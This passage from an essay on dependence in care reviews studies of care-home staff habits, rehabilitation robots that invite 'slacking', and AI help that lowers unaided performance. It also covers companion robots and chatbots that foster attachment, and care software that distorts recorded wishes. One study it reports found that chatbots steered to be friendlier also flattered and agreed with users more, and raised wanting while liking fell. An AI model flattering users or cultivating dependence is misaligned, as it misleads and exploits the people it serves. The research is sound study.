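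In another American home, 66 percent of the residents' behaviour during personal care was independent and 10 percent dependent. Staff gave no response half the time, supported dependence 30 percent of the time and supported independence 11 percent of the time. Baltes called the two habits the *dependency-support script* and the *independence-ignore script*. Nobody had planned either one. It is ordinary good manners to leave an adult alone while she washes her face, and the homes aimed to preserve residents' independence for as long as possible.

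Baltes interpreted these patterns using learning theory. Someone reliably came when residents needed help, but nobody came when they managed alone, so a lonely resident had a reason to need help. On this interpretation, a resident who asked for help with her hair might partly have been asking for company. But residents seldom asked for help, and staff usually took the initiative. In one of the Berlin studies, more than 80 percent of residents' dependent behaviour was doing what someone else had told them to do.

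The largest American study counts against the idea that these habits steadily train people into dependence. Over six months, residents' behaviour barely changed, and people who had lived in the home for years were no more dependent than recent arrivals. As Lukas notes, that second comparison was between different people, and the frailest long-stay residents may have died before anyone observed them. Even so, Baltes's team had clearer evidence that staff reward dependence than that this makes residents more dependent. The team also found that training could change how staff responded.

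More recent interviews include the kind of request that Baltes's observers rarely saw. For *Behavioral choices and enabling conditions for implementing independence-supportive care among nursing assistants* (2026), Chen, Cheng and colleagues interviewed 12 nursing assistants in five homes in Hunan, China. One described a woman who had disliked lying in bed and insisted on her wheelchair until she broke her leg. She got used to bed while she could not sit up, and now she refuses the wheelchair because sitting makes her dizzy. Her refusal is sincere and the dizziness is presumably real, but a month of bed rest can cause dizziness, so her refusal may be weak evidence of what she would want after a few weeks of sitting up a little longer each day.

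Other requests in Hunan had nothing to do with lost ability. Some residents saw a neighbour being fed and wanted the same, or said that they had paid for the service and shouldn't have to do the work. Families asked staff to do more so that the resident could do less. The assistants also had reasons to take over, since bathing a resident is quicker than waiting while she bathes herself, and some feared losing part of their pay if a resident fell. These accounts come from staff, and those who are short of time may find it convenient to attribute the dependence to residents' wishes.

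A robot doesn't have to hurry to the next room, so it could wait while someone struggles with a sleeve. But a robot that helps whenever a person struggles and leaves whenever she manages alone would repeat both of Baltes's scripts more consistently than any care worker.

### Slacking

Engineers who build rehabilitation robots have the most exact account of how help reduces effort, because their machines measure force. These robots move a patient's arm or legs through an exercise after a stroke or a spinal injury. *Review of control strategies for robotic movement training after neurologic injury* (Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer, 2009) reports that people with partial spinal cord injuries used 60 percent less energy when they walked in a robot that held their legs firmly to a set path than when therapists supported them by hand. In another experiment, stroke patients who practised reaching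 with a robot let it take over the lifting.

Researchers call this *slacking*, a decrease in effort or attention because the machine will make up the difference. A patient may not notice she is doing it. *Neuromotor recovery from stroke* describes a model in which the nervous system adjusts each movement to keep down a combination of error and effort. When a robot removes the error, the patient can ease off without moving less accurately, so her effort gradually falls. Slacking can also occur with robots that help only after the patient pushes hard enough to trigger them. She can learn to give that one push and let the robot complete the movement.

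Marchal-Crespo and Reinkensmeyer hypothesize that a robot that encourages slacking could reduce recovery. They infer this lasting harm from a measured drop in effort. They also give reasons why help can increase practice. A stroke patient in one of their studies asked, "If I can't do it once, why do it a hundred times?" For someone who can't lift her arm at all, a robot that lifts it may be the reason she keeps exercising.

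The usual remedy is *assist-as-needed* control, in which the robot adjusts its help after every attempt:

next assistance = f × current assistance + g × error

The gain, g, sets how strongly the robot responds to the patient's errors. The forgetting factor, f, is the share of its current help that the robot carries over to the next attempt. If f is below 1, the help fades unless the patient keeps making errors.

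In an example with invented numbers, a woman needs 10 units of force to raise her arm. After her stroke she could supply only 6, so the robot now supplies the other 4. She has since recovered and could supply all 10. Here g is 0.5, and the error is the number of units by which she and the robot together fall short. The table shows where the robot's help settles after many attempts.

| What she does | Help with f = 1 | Shortfall with f = 1 | Help with f = 0.9 | Shortfall with f = 0.9 |
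|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplies just enough to raise her arm | 4 | 0 | Fades towards 0 | 0 |
| Keeps supplying 6 | 4 | 0 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| Stops trying | 10 | 0 | 8.33 | 1.67 |

With f at 1, the robot never detects that she has recovered. Her 6 units and its 4 raise the arm, the error is zero, and the next assistance is 4 again, on every attempt. If she eases off, the robot makes up the difference, and its help stays at the higher level. If she stops trying, its help goes from 4 to 7, then 8.5, then 9.25, until the robot does all the lifting. The exercise looks like a success at each stage because the arm goes up.

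With f at 0.9, the robot provides 3.6 units on the next attempt and she has to supply 6.4. If she keeps making up the difference, its help falls to about 1.4 units after ten attempts and 0.5 after twenty. If she doesn't, her arm stops a little short of the target, which cues her to try harder.

Setting f to 1 does not always cause this. MIT-MANUS, one of the first therapy robots tested clinically, used a rule of this kind with f equal to 1. Such a robot can still withdraw help if its measure of error goes negative when a patient does better than the exercise requires. The problem arises when the robot registers only failure. It is natural to build a home robot that way, because its purpose is to get the task done and nobody measures how much the user contributed.

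Fading also has drawbacks. A woman who can't supply more than 6 units gets the same result as one who won't, and her arm stops 0.67 short every time. That small failure is useful during an exercise, but it could cause a fall on the way to the toilet, and for someone with a progressive disease it would be a daily reminder of what she has lost. Fading also relies on the user caring about the error. In the bottom row of the table, a woman who doesn't care whether her arm reaches the target still gets 83 percent of the lifting done for her. Engineers are still working on the problem, and *Model Predictive Control-Based Assist-as-Needed Strategy for Reducing Motor Slacking in Robot-Assisted Rehabilitation* proposed another controller to address it in 2026.

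Helpers can gradually reduce prompts, much as they can reduce force. In *How does it feel to be helped using minimal cognitive assistance* (2026), people with brain injuries did everyday tasks with a helper who gave them time to think, then asked questions, and told them what to do only when they were stuck. Most felt they had done the tasks themselves, even though all of them had needed direct instruction at some point. One woman was glad of the instruction because she didn't know how to melt butter. A robot could follow the same order, and its user might keep the confidence that the residents who were helped in Avorn and Langer's study seem to have lost.

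### Fractions with and without a chatbot

The best evidence that AI help can have this kind of effect comes from experiments on arithmetic. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,222 Americans online for three randomised trials and analysed the results of 1,058. In the first trial, all participants worked through 15 fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. It already had the solutions, so they could get one just by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and they did the last three problems alone.

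| Trial | Solved alone, after AI help | Solved alone, no AI earlier | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, no AI earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants who had the chatbot could pass that test by copying its answers. The second trial screened everyone beforehand without AI. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. Both differences were significant in the reading trial. So all three trials found that people do worse alone after AI help, and two found that they also give up more often.

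How people used the chatbot seemed to affect how well they later did without it. In the second trial, 61 percent of those who had it said they mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who asked for hints solved 76 percent, about the same as people who never had the chatbot. But participants chose how to use it, and the ones who wanted answers may have been less interested in fractions to begin with.

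Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Quick answers may change how long people think a task should take, so that working unaided feels like more effort. People who never struggle with a problem also don't find out what they can do. Both explanations would apply to the man and his bread. But the comparison group had just practised on a dozen problems unaided, so part of the gap may reflect learning the chatbot users missed rather than ability they lost.

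The trials' conditions were very different from those in a care home. The participants were online workers who spent about 15 minutes on school exercises, and their pay did not depend on their answers. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately after removing the chatbot, so the effect may have worn off by that evening. A resident who stops walking to the dining room loses muscle over months, which is worse than a drop in patience and takes longer to reverse. She also has stronger reasons to persist than an online worker doing fractions. The researchers also didn't ask participants whether they wanted the chatbot back, so the trials show a change in effort and performance but not in what people ask for.

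### Do people who need care want robots more?

If needing help makes people want more of it, those who depend on care should be keener on care robots than those who don't, and two surveys suggest that they are. For *The Care-Dependent are Less Averse to Care Robots* (2023), Schönmann, Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 1,273 Americans online to imagine living in a care home where either a person or a robot helped them wash and brought them a glass of water. Most were less comfortable with the robot, but the 114 who said they already needed nursing care were about equally comfortable with both. Among those who read about the robot, people who needed care rated their comfort at being washed 1.3 points higher on a 0-to-6 scale than the others did, after allowing for age and sex.

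Lee, Yeung and colleagues (2024) surveyed 385 people aged 65 and over in Hong Kong for *Comparison of assistance preferences of older adults with different functional dependence levels*. Participants rated who should help with each of 48 tasks, from 1 (only a human) to 5 (only a robot). The groups differed greatly on bathing, where people who could look after themselves averaged 1.86, those who were partly dependent 3.37 and those who were dependent 3.56. But all three groups wanted a human to feed them and were happy for a robot to mop the floor.

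Neither survey can show that dependence caused these attitudes, because each questioned different people once and compared them. The groups may have differed before anyone needed care. In the American survey, 74 percent of those who needed care were men, compared with 40 percent of the whole sample, and the average participant was 47. Schönmann and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and general attitudes to robots, and a smaller difference in attitudes remained, but they couldn't adjust for differences they hadn't asked about. Only 57 of the people who needed care read about a robot. In Hong Kong, interviewers approached people in public places, so they met only dependent people who still went out.

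If dependence did change what these people wanted, it could have made their preferences better informed. Someone who has been washed by a series of strangers compares the robot with the care she actually gets, while a healthy person compares it with an ideal nurse. Or it could have made their preferences adaptive, by leaving them with fewer options. Lee, Yeung and colleagues suspect that many of their dependent participants had nobody to help them bathe, in which case the alternative to a robot was going unwashed.

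The Hong Kong survey by Lee, Yeung and colleagues excluded anyone who had used a robot, so using one can't have created the preferences they found. To learn whether help from a machine makes people want more of it, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they received it, and compare them with similar people who didn't. The direction of any change isn't certain in advance, either. Schönmann and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people who rated their health as poor preferred a human carer.

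### Saving energy and keeping control

A good reply to the worry about lost practice is that people have limited energy. A woman with heart failure who spends hers on washing may have none left for her grandchildren. Baltes herself came to this view, arguing in *The Many Faces of Dependency in Old Age* (1996) that giving up some activities can be a sensible way to keep others. The ability to do a task the person no longer cares about may be worth losing. But this argument depends on the saved energy going to something else. In one of the American homes her team observed, about half of what residents did was sit passively, so it would be unwise to assume that help with washing makes people more active the rest of the day.

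Disabled activists go further and reject the idea that independence means doing things unaided. Simon Brisenden, a British campaigner, wrote in *Independent Living and the Medical Model of Disability* (1986) that independent people are those who have taken control of their lives and choose how to lead them. By this definition, someone who employs an assistant to get her up in 20 minutes and then goes to work is more independent than someone who spends two hours getting up by herself because a therapist thinks it is good for her. By the same reasoning, a robot that withholds help to train its user would take away her independence, even if it preserved her arm strength.

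*The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976) gives this view some support. Langer and Judith Rodin told one group of nursing-home residents that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices, and gave each a plant to look after. They told a second group that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered those residents' plants. The first group became more alert, more active and happier. But besides making more decisions, its members were also doing more, so the experiment can't separate the effects of control from those of practice.

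The two often go together outside experiments too. A man who can't eat breakfast without his robot has less control over his life when it breaks down or its maker raises the price. Some ability to manage alone, or a second source of help, is part of what lets him refuse the robot's help. He can only choose to hand over a task if he knows roughly what he is giving up, which is hard to know after a year without trying the task himself.

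Assist-as-needed control could respect this if the user, rather than the engineer, decided which tasks the robot should gradually help less with. A woman might want less help over time when she practises walking, because she hopes to walk to the shop again. She might want the same amount of help as now when she washes. She might also ask the robot to hold back one morning a month, to see how she manages. If she still wants the help after that, her request is much better evidence of what she wants than if she had never tried managing with less.

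## Getting used to and becoming attached to companion systems

A woman who chats with a robot at breakfast can get used to its company and miss it when it is gone, even though it doesn't take over a task she could forget how to do. It is then hard to know whether she wants to keep the robot because it is good company or because she now feels bad without it.

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish *liking*, the pleasure an activity gives, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it again. The two usually go together, but a smoker can crave the tenth cigarette of the day and hardly enjoy it. One explanation, which Richard Solomon and John Corbit proposed in 1974, is that a pleasure sets off an opposite reaction that grows stronger with repetition, so the activity becomes less enjoyable and stopping it hurts more. If people responded to companion robots this way, they would refuse to give them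 back long after they had stopped enjoying them.

A more charitable reading is that people who want to keep a companion robot value something about it that loneliness and depression scales don't measure. People accept that a dog is worth keeping without asking for its owner's depression score. But if every wish to keep a robot counted as proof of some hidden value, no finding could count against a robot. The reading is more convincing when people can say what they get from the robot and still want it after a period without it, and when people who find it dull give it up.

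### A month with a friendlier or colder chatbot

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether liking and wanting diverge in 3,534 UK adults. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and then, about a month later, answered more questions. The researchers recruited both groups online from the general public, not from people in care.

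Kirk and colleagues used a method called steering to vary how friendly each participant's chatbot was. They call the friendly behaviour "relationship-seeking", and it includes jokes, a distinct personality, displays of emotion, claims to have lived through things, and signs of interest in the user.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer until it produces the next word. The researchers took an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, and added a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector v, to the activations at one of its middle layers:

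steered activations = original activations + λ × v

They trained v on about 16,000 pairs of replies, one friendly and one detached. The training aimed to make the friendly reply more likely and the detached one less likely than in the unmodified model when v was added, and the reverse when it was subtracted. The multiplier λ controls how friendly the model is. The trials used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) through 0 (the model's ordinary manner) to +1 (the friendliest).

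Written instructions to be friendly would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them. When simulated users asked for a change of manner halfway through a conversation, models following instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point friendliness scale, while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point. However, the friendlier the steering setting, the more the model flattered users and agreed with them, so the trials can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

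Each person was randomly assigned a setting. Whether they discussed personal and emotional topics or British government policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations, were also randomized.

After the first conversation, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging than the cold versions on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. About half of the narrowing came from people tiring of the friendly versions, and the rest from people finding the cold ones more engaging. Ratings of the friendly versions fell only slightly, by 0.17 points per session, or roughly 3 points in a month. Participants found the two versions equally helpful throughout. A company that compared the versions after a single conversation, as companies commonly do when they train on people's preferences, would overestimate how much users will go on liking friendliness.

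Participants came to want the conversations more, even as they liked them less. Every Friday, they rated how much they agreed that they felt sad their conversations were over for the week, a measure Kirk and colleagues call separation distress. It averaged 6 points higher with the friendly versions than with the cold ones. It also rose by about 2 points a week across all participants, and somewhat faster at the friendlier settings. This pattern need not be a bad sign, since excitement also fades and attachment deepens in good marriages. But Kirk and colleagues point out that participants also felt less understood as the weeks went by, especially with the friendlier versions, which is not what people hope for from a deepening relationship.

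Most of the rise in sadness came in the fourth and last week, when the conversations were ending for good. In the first three weeks, participants who had "finished this week" would resume on Monday. They may have reported more sadness in the last week because they were losing more, even if they were no more attached than before. They were also losing a small income, since the study paid £12 an hour. Neither point explains why people with friendly versions were sadder than people with cold ones, but both make the upward trend weaker evidence of growing attachment.

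The best evidence that friendly conversation with the chatbot made people want more of it comes from how likely they said they were to seek AI companionship in future. After a few hours of conversation spread over a month, people who had used a friendly version rated themselves about 6 points more likely to do so than people who had used a cold one, adjusting for their answers at the start. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the difference is unlikely to reflect earlier interest in AI companions. Among people who had only one session, friendliness made no detectable difference a month later.

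Liking, sadness at parting and demand for future companionship all peaked at a friendliness setting of about +0.5 and were lower for the friendliest version. Kirk and colleagues also rated 100 commercial and open models on the same kind of friendliness. The typical model released in 2025 corresponded to a setting of about +0.3, close to the peak.

#### The 23 percent

Kirk and colleagues then estimated two trends for each participant, one for liking and one for sadness at parting, and grouped participants by whether each trend went up or down.

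| | Sadness at parting rose | Sadness at parting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The researchers interpret the 23.0 percent of participants who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less as showing signs of dependence forming. But the main classification used only the direction of each trend, so a very slight change could count. Sadness, the measure of wanting, rose for 68 percent of participants, and liking fell for 41 percent. If the two trends were unrelated, about 28 percent would have shown both by chance. The actual share was lower because liking and wanting tended to move together.

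The comparison between versions is more informative. Kirk and colleagues express it as a *number needed to harm*, which is how many people must be exposed to something for one more of them to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 ÷ (risk with exposure − risk without it)

For friendly versions compared with cold ones, the number was 23, so friendliness put about 4 more people in every 100 into the group that wanted more and liked less. For people who discussed emotional topics with a friendly version, compared with those who discussed policy with a cold one, it was 11, or about 9 more people in every 100. These effects are modest, but they could reach many people through a product with millions of users. Calling them "harm" assumes that wanting more and liking less is bad for people, which depends on how else they were affected during the month.

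Participants completed standard scales of depression and anxiety, loneliness, well-being and contact with other people before and after the month. The system's friendliness made no detectable difference to emotional or social health, and the trial was large enough to rule out all but very small effects. People felt slightly better right after talking to a friendly version, but this effect shrank over the month.

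Those results come from comparing one chatbot with another, so they don't show whether a month of chatting did people any good. To judge that, Kirk and colleagues compared the two trials, although people had not been randomly assigned to one trial or the other. People who had discussed their feelings with the chatbot for a month had no better emotional health than people who had talked to it once, and were very slightly worse off than people who had spent the month debating policy with it. Yet the emotional conversations increased people's desire for future AI companionship by 7.5 points.

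The scales covered well-being, so they would probably have detected a large improvement in how people felt. But 93 percent of participants said they had enjoyed the study, and enjoyment is a good reason to want more of something. That could explain the 45 percent whose liking rose along with their wanting, but it less easily explains those who were enjoying the chatbot less and still felt sadder to stop.

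It is unclear how far these findings apply to care. The study paid participants to talk to the chatbot for a few minutes a day, and most presumably had other people to talk to. An 85-year-old who lives alone with a robot might get much more from it, and might also lose much more if someone took it away.

### When the robot leaves

Yamazaki, Nishio and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term effect of the absence of a companion robot on older adults*, studied what happens when older people lose a companion robot. They lent RoBoHoN robots to older people in and around Osaka for one to four months, took the robots back, and interviewed 13 of the users two months later. The average age was 83. All but one lived alone at home, and most had some cognitive decline.

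Twelve of the 13 said they had felt lonely after the robot left. For nine of them the feeling passed within a week, as housework, day care or an eye problem took up their attention. One woman said that "humans can get used to situations". For the other three, the loneliness took a month or longer to pass. One of them still thought about the robot about seven times a day, and a neighbour had lent her a talking, animal-shaped thermometer as a substitute.

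The hardest case was a woman of 83, the only participant who lived in a nursing home. She had screamed and shouted every day before the robot came, and after it left she did so more often, especially at night. Her carers realised only then that talking to it had calmed her. One carer said they should not bring the robot back if it was going to be taken away again. Staff who judged the robot only while she had it would have missed both how much it helped her and how badly she would take its loss.

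That sample of 13 people probably understates the distress, because the researchers left out three other users who had bought a RoBoHoN of their own when the trial one went back, and who may have been among the most attached. Their purchases are also stronger evidence that they wanted a robot than anything they might have said in an interview.

Participants described a quick recovery, but their average agreement with "I feel lonely", on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.8 when the robot left to 2.8 two months later. They may have stopped missing the robot but still felt lonelier without its company. The study had no comparison group who kept their robots, so it cannot rule out other causes.

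Nobody regretted having had the robot. However, the team that had lent it to them asked whether they felt fortunate to have had its company, and a polite person would have found it hard to say no. Some details that participants volunteered are more persuasive. The woman in the nursing home still got up and opened her curtains at the times the robot used to suggest. Another woman, who used to do her colouring in silence at the day centre, said she had become more open and now enjoyed being spoken to. A loneliness scale might not register these benefits, which outlasted the robot. But one participant had worried so much about when the robot would start talking in the morning that her daughter thought she might be relieved it had gone.

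Like Jan Worrell with ElliQ, the woman who did the colouring was reluctant at first. According to her family, she was upset when the robot answered badly and took about a month to get used to it. She then came to rely on it and made it a cushion because she thought it must be cold.

### Getting it back

The first five people in the withdrawal study are probably the five women in the 18-month case series by Nagata and colleagues, judging by their ages, their relatives and the cushion. If so, the women had the robot for some weeks or months, lost it for two months, and then had it back for 18 months, after which four of the five wanted to keep it. That counts in favour of the charitable reading. If they had wanted the robot only because losing it hurt, the wish should have faded once the hurt did, and for most of them the hurt lasted a week or less.

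Nagata and colleagues measured the women's loneliness on a scale from 20 to 80, where higher scores are worse.

| Woman | Start | 4 months | 8 months | 13 months | 18 months | Wanted to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 87 | 51 | 43 | 39 | 45 | 48 | Yes |
| Aged 85, with Parkinson's disease | 39 | 44 | 43 | 42 | 35 | Yes |
| Aged 90 | 45 | 29 | 30 | 22 | 33 | Yes |
| Aged 85, with psychosis | 47 | 42 | 46 | 43 | 45 | Yes |
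| Aged 86 | 34 | 22 | 24 | 28 | 26 | No |
| Average | 43.2 | 36.0 | 36.4 | 36.0 | 37.4 | |

Nagata and colleagues say that several women were less lonely at four months but that the improvement did not last. They link this to a *novelty effect*, in which people respond well to a device because it is new and lose interest as they get used to it. That describes the 87-year-old and the woman with psychosis fairly well, since both ended up close to where they had started, but it doesn't describe the group as a whole. The average loneliness score fell by about 7 points in the first four months and stayed near that level until the end, and all five women finished below their starting scores.

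The starting scores may be misleading, however. Nagata and colleagues appear to have taken them in May 2021, just before the robots came back. If these are the same women, they had then been without the robot for about two months, the same period over which Yamazaki and colleagues saw loneliness rise. Part of the improvement may therefore be recovery from the loneliness caused by losing the robot the first time, rather than relief from loneliness the women would have felt if they had never had one.

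The depression scores have a different weakness. Four of the five women started at 1 or 2 on a scale that runs up to 15, so they had almost no room to improve. The robot could have made their days much more pleasant without changing those scores, so the lack of improvement is weak evidence that it did them no good.

When Nagata and colleagues asked the women and their carers what was good about the robot, the most common answer was that it gave useful information at the right time, followed by encouragement and casual greetings. One woman said that when she greeted it in the morning it told her the date and the weather, "and that creates my rhythm". These benefits are modest but specific, and depression and loneliness scales are not designed to detect them. The most common complaint was that the robot's conversation could be slow, repetitive or off topic. Even the woman who gave up the robot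 because it was repetitive agreed that it was better than no company. Her refusal suggests that these users could still reject the robot when it bored them, though one refusal among five is weak evidence.

The woman with psychosis also seems to have been attached to her particular robot and the time they had spent together. She put something cold beside it after it commented on the heat. When the researchers replaced it with an identical robot, the count of days since it was first switched on went back to zero, which confused her. Someone who valued only the information about the weather would have had little reason to mind. This kind of attachment can persist whatever the robot does for her health.

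### Does the novelty wear off?

A novelty effect would make a companion look better in a short trial than in a long one. Studies of Hyodol, the Korean grandchild doll, have found evidence for and against this effect. Nagata and colleagues cite an earlier study in which users' depressive symptoms had fallen after three months but were no longer significantly lower after six. The study followed 180 isolated older people on low incomes during the Covid pandemic, which may have affected their mood as much as the doll did.

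In *Socially Assistive Robot Hyodol for Depressive Symptoms of Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) report that the benefit was still there at about six months. Among 278 people in parts of South Korea with few medical services, the average score on a 15-point depression scale fell from 6.7 to 5.1, and the number at high risk of depression fell from 92 to 51. Loneliness also fell by about 3 points on the 20-to-80 scale.

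The study had no control group, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement the doll caused. Participants also had home care visits and video interviews with mental health professionals, and the researchers chose them from people who had agreed to receive such help. Most started in winter and finished in summer or autumn, so the change of season may have lifted their mood. People with high depression scores also tend to score lower the next time, even without treatment. Those who most often started a free conversation with the doll improved most, but people whose mood is lifting may also feel more like talking. The 14 participants whom clinicians diagnosed with significant depressive symptoms did not clearly improve. Jung and colleagues' doll could hold free conversations, so it may have taken longer to become dull than the doll with recorded lines that Lee and colleagues gave to Korean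 Americans.

Lee and colleagues compared 24 people who kept that doll with 11 who returned it, but the comparison didn't include six more who had given theirs back within a week. With those six, 17 of 41 people decided against the doll, so interest in it was weaker than the comparison suggests. The people who kept it were much keener to show it to family and friends than those in the comparison who returned it. The doll may have been worth having as something to talk about with other people, another benefit that a depression scale would miss.

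Users noticeably lose interest in some robots within days. In *Older adults using Pleo for two weeks*, Baisch and Kolling (2026) gave a robot dinosaur to 29 older people, some in nursing homes and some in their own homes. Most used it slightly less as the fortnight went on, and by the end they accepted it less in some respects than at the start. The drop was clearest among people with little social support. Baisch and Kolling suggest that playing with the robot may have made people more aware of their loneliness. Their study did not test that explanation, but the result is a reason not to assume that lonely people will become attached to any companion they are given.

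Attachment does not always grow with exposure. In *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020), 14 residents of two retirement villages met Pepper, a humanoid robot, twice a week for four weeks. The researchers had expected the residents to become more attached over time but found no significant change. Most people's attachment stayed low or medium. Two people were highly attached at the first measurement and remained so.

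But the researchers first measured attachment after the fourth session, so they could not have seen a rise in the first two weeks. Each resident spent a total of at most an hour with the robot, which told them about the Seven Wonders of the World. With 14 people, only a large change would have been noticeable. The study is better evidence that people form little attachment during an hour of lessons than that they form little while living with a robot.

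The Pepper results support the charitable reading well. At the end of the study, 13 of the 14 residents said they would like to use the robot every day or every week, although only two were highly attached to it. Eight thought it would be useful as a helper, for instance with tasks, information or monitoring their health. People can want a robot because they think it would be useful, without depending on it emotionally. But these residents had not yet lived with the robot, so they were predicting what they would want. The nine who wanted daily use also predicted that they wouldn't get bored.

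Repetition is a weaker explanation of lost interest now that language models can talk about almost anything. Several users of the older robots complained that they had heard it all before. Kirk and colleagues' chatbot did not rely on recorded lines, and its friendly versions still lost some appeal, though only about 3 points over 20 conversations. If newer companions stay interesting for longer, fewer people will give them up out of boredom. That would be good for users who benefit from them, but boredom also leads some people to stop using a device that does them no good.

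### Loneliness among users in Guangzhou

An older person's artificial companion can be a chatbot app rather than a robot. Chen, Yang and Chang (2026), in *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, surveyed 427 people aged 60 and over in the Chinese city of Guangzhou. In the previous three months, 168 of them had used a conversational AI system for company, to share their day or their feelings, or for reassurance. Most used Doubao, a general chatbot app.

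These users were less lonely than other people with the same average amount of contact with family and friends. They scored about 1.2 points lower on a scale from 3 to 9, after the researchers adjusted for differences such as age, education, health and bereavement. The gap was 1.6 points among people with fewer contacts and 0.7 among those with more. We would expect this pattern if AI companionship helped most when people had little human company.

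Among users, the association ran the other way. Chen, Yang and Chang asked them how much they relied on AI to calm down when upset, felt unsettled when it was unavailable, found it hard to stop talking to it, and struggled to manage their emotions without it, then averaged the answers into a dependence score from 1 to 5. Each extra point of dependence was associated with 0.75 more points of loneliness, even among people who used AI equally often. Loneliness had no clear link to how often people used AI. A service that monitored only hours of use could therefore overlook the people who are struggling.

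The two findings are compatible, since the first compares users with non-users and the second compares users with one another. Neither shows cause, because the researchers surveyed everyone only once. Users had more education and were more confident with apps, and adjusting for such differences never removes all of them. Someone who had tried a chatbot for company, felt worse and stopped would count as a non-user, which would make the remaining users look better off. Loneliness may lead people to depend more on AI, or depending on it may make them lonelier. Someone going through a bad time might also score high on both.

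The wording of the loneliness scale also matters. One of its three questions is how often a person lacks companionship. A woman who talks to Doubao every evening might answer "hardly ever" because she counts it as a companion. Her answer could mean that the AI has relieved her loneliness, or that she now uses the word "companionship" more loosely. In a survey like this, a loneliness scale may measure some of an artificial companion's value, but only if the person already regards it as company.

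*How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (*Psychological Science*, 2026) followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months, which helps to show whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, reports that loneliness may lead people to seek company from chatbots, which may then make them lonelier. If so, the companion helps to create the need it appears to meet. But the researchers did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, so a bereavement or an illness could have caused both the loneliness and the use. The participants were also adults in general, and the results may differ for older people with care needs.

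In a controlled trial reported in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, Li, Folk and colleagues (2026) assigned 296 first-year students to two weeks of texting with a chatbot, texting with a randomly chosen fellow student, or writing a short journal entry. The chatbot did not bring the same psychological benefits as the fellow student, even though the researchers had designed it to be consistently supportive and had done nothing to make the student a good listener.

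First-term students are surrounded by possible friends, and an 85-year-old who lives alone may not be. But the trial included an alternative that the women in Osaka did not have. When four of the five asked to keep RoBoHoN, they were choosing between the robot and no robot, so their answers don't show whether they would have preferred someone to ring them every morning.

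## How systems affect which wishes are expressed and recorded

Habit, attachment and lost ability can all change what a person wants. But her wishes are often recorded through software, so the record can change, or be wrong from the start, even when her wishes stay the same.

A woman who lost her speech in a stroke might want to keep bathing in the evening, as she always has.

1. The council's care-planning software lists help with bathing but no choice of time.
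2. She starts typing that she wants her bath at night. Her communication aid suggests "I would like a bath tonight", and she accepts it because typing tires her.
3. A note-taking tool on the social worker's laptop transcribes the sentence.
4. The tool reduces an hour of conversation to a page, which says that she needs help with bathing.
5. A manager who has never met her reads the page and books a carer for eight in the morning.

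None of these steps involves a glaring mistake, and what the manager reads is true. If the woman complains in the spring and a social worker records the complaint, her file will seem to show that she changed her mind.

### Menus and defaults

People can't choose an option that nobody offers them. If the council added evening visits to its list and the woman picked one, its data would show new demand for evening visits, although only the list had changed. Defaults can also mislead. If the software books a morning visit unless someone objects, her silence looks like agreement. She may agree, or she may not know that she can object, or she may not want to be a nuisance.

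Replacing the menu with an open question solves only part of the problem, because people rarely ask for services they have never heard of. A list of examples can prompt people to express wishes they would not have written in a blank box, provided the list leaves room for other answers and someone reads them.

Huang (2026), in *Perceived Algorithmic Care Intensity and Older Adults' Autonomy in Community Smart Care*, studied how older people in China feel when a system starts arranging things for them. In early interviews, people said things such as "many things are no longer decided by me first". Huang then randomly gave 233 people aged 60 and over one of two descriptions of a community care system. The more automated system monitored residents continuously, and its alerts and suggestions shaped their care. The less automated one mainly recorded and displayed information, and residents and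 staff decided on care by talking it over.

| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Less automated | More automated |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling that the system decides | 4.13 | 4.43 |
| Feeling watched | 3.95 | 4.27 |
| Feeling in charge of one's own care | 4.06 | 3.66 |

The differences are statistically significant but modest, and participants only read about the systems. The less automated version also included more conversation with staff, so participants may have responded to that rather than to the algorithm's smaller role.

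Huang also surveyed 298 people who had used or come across real services of this kind. Those who saw more algorithmic involvement in their care felt less in charge of it and felt more strongly that the system was deciding for them. Among people who were more competent with digital technology, the link between algorithmic involvement and feeling that the system was deciding for them was weaker, but the link with feeling watched was not clearly different. A single survey can't show whether the systems made people feel powerless or people who already felt powerless noticed the systems more.

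Both studies measured how autonomous people felt, which can differ from how many options they had. A woman who picks a morning visit from a list may feel entirely in charge if she doesn't know that evening visits exist. Asking her whether she feels in control would not reveal that the list left them out.

### Communication aids that finish the sentence

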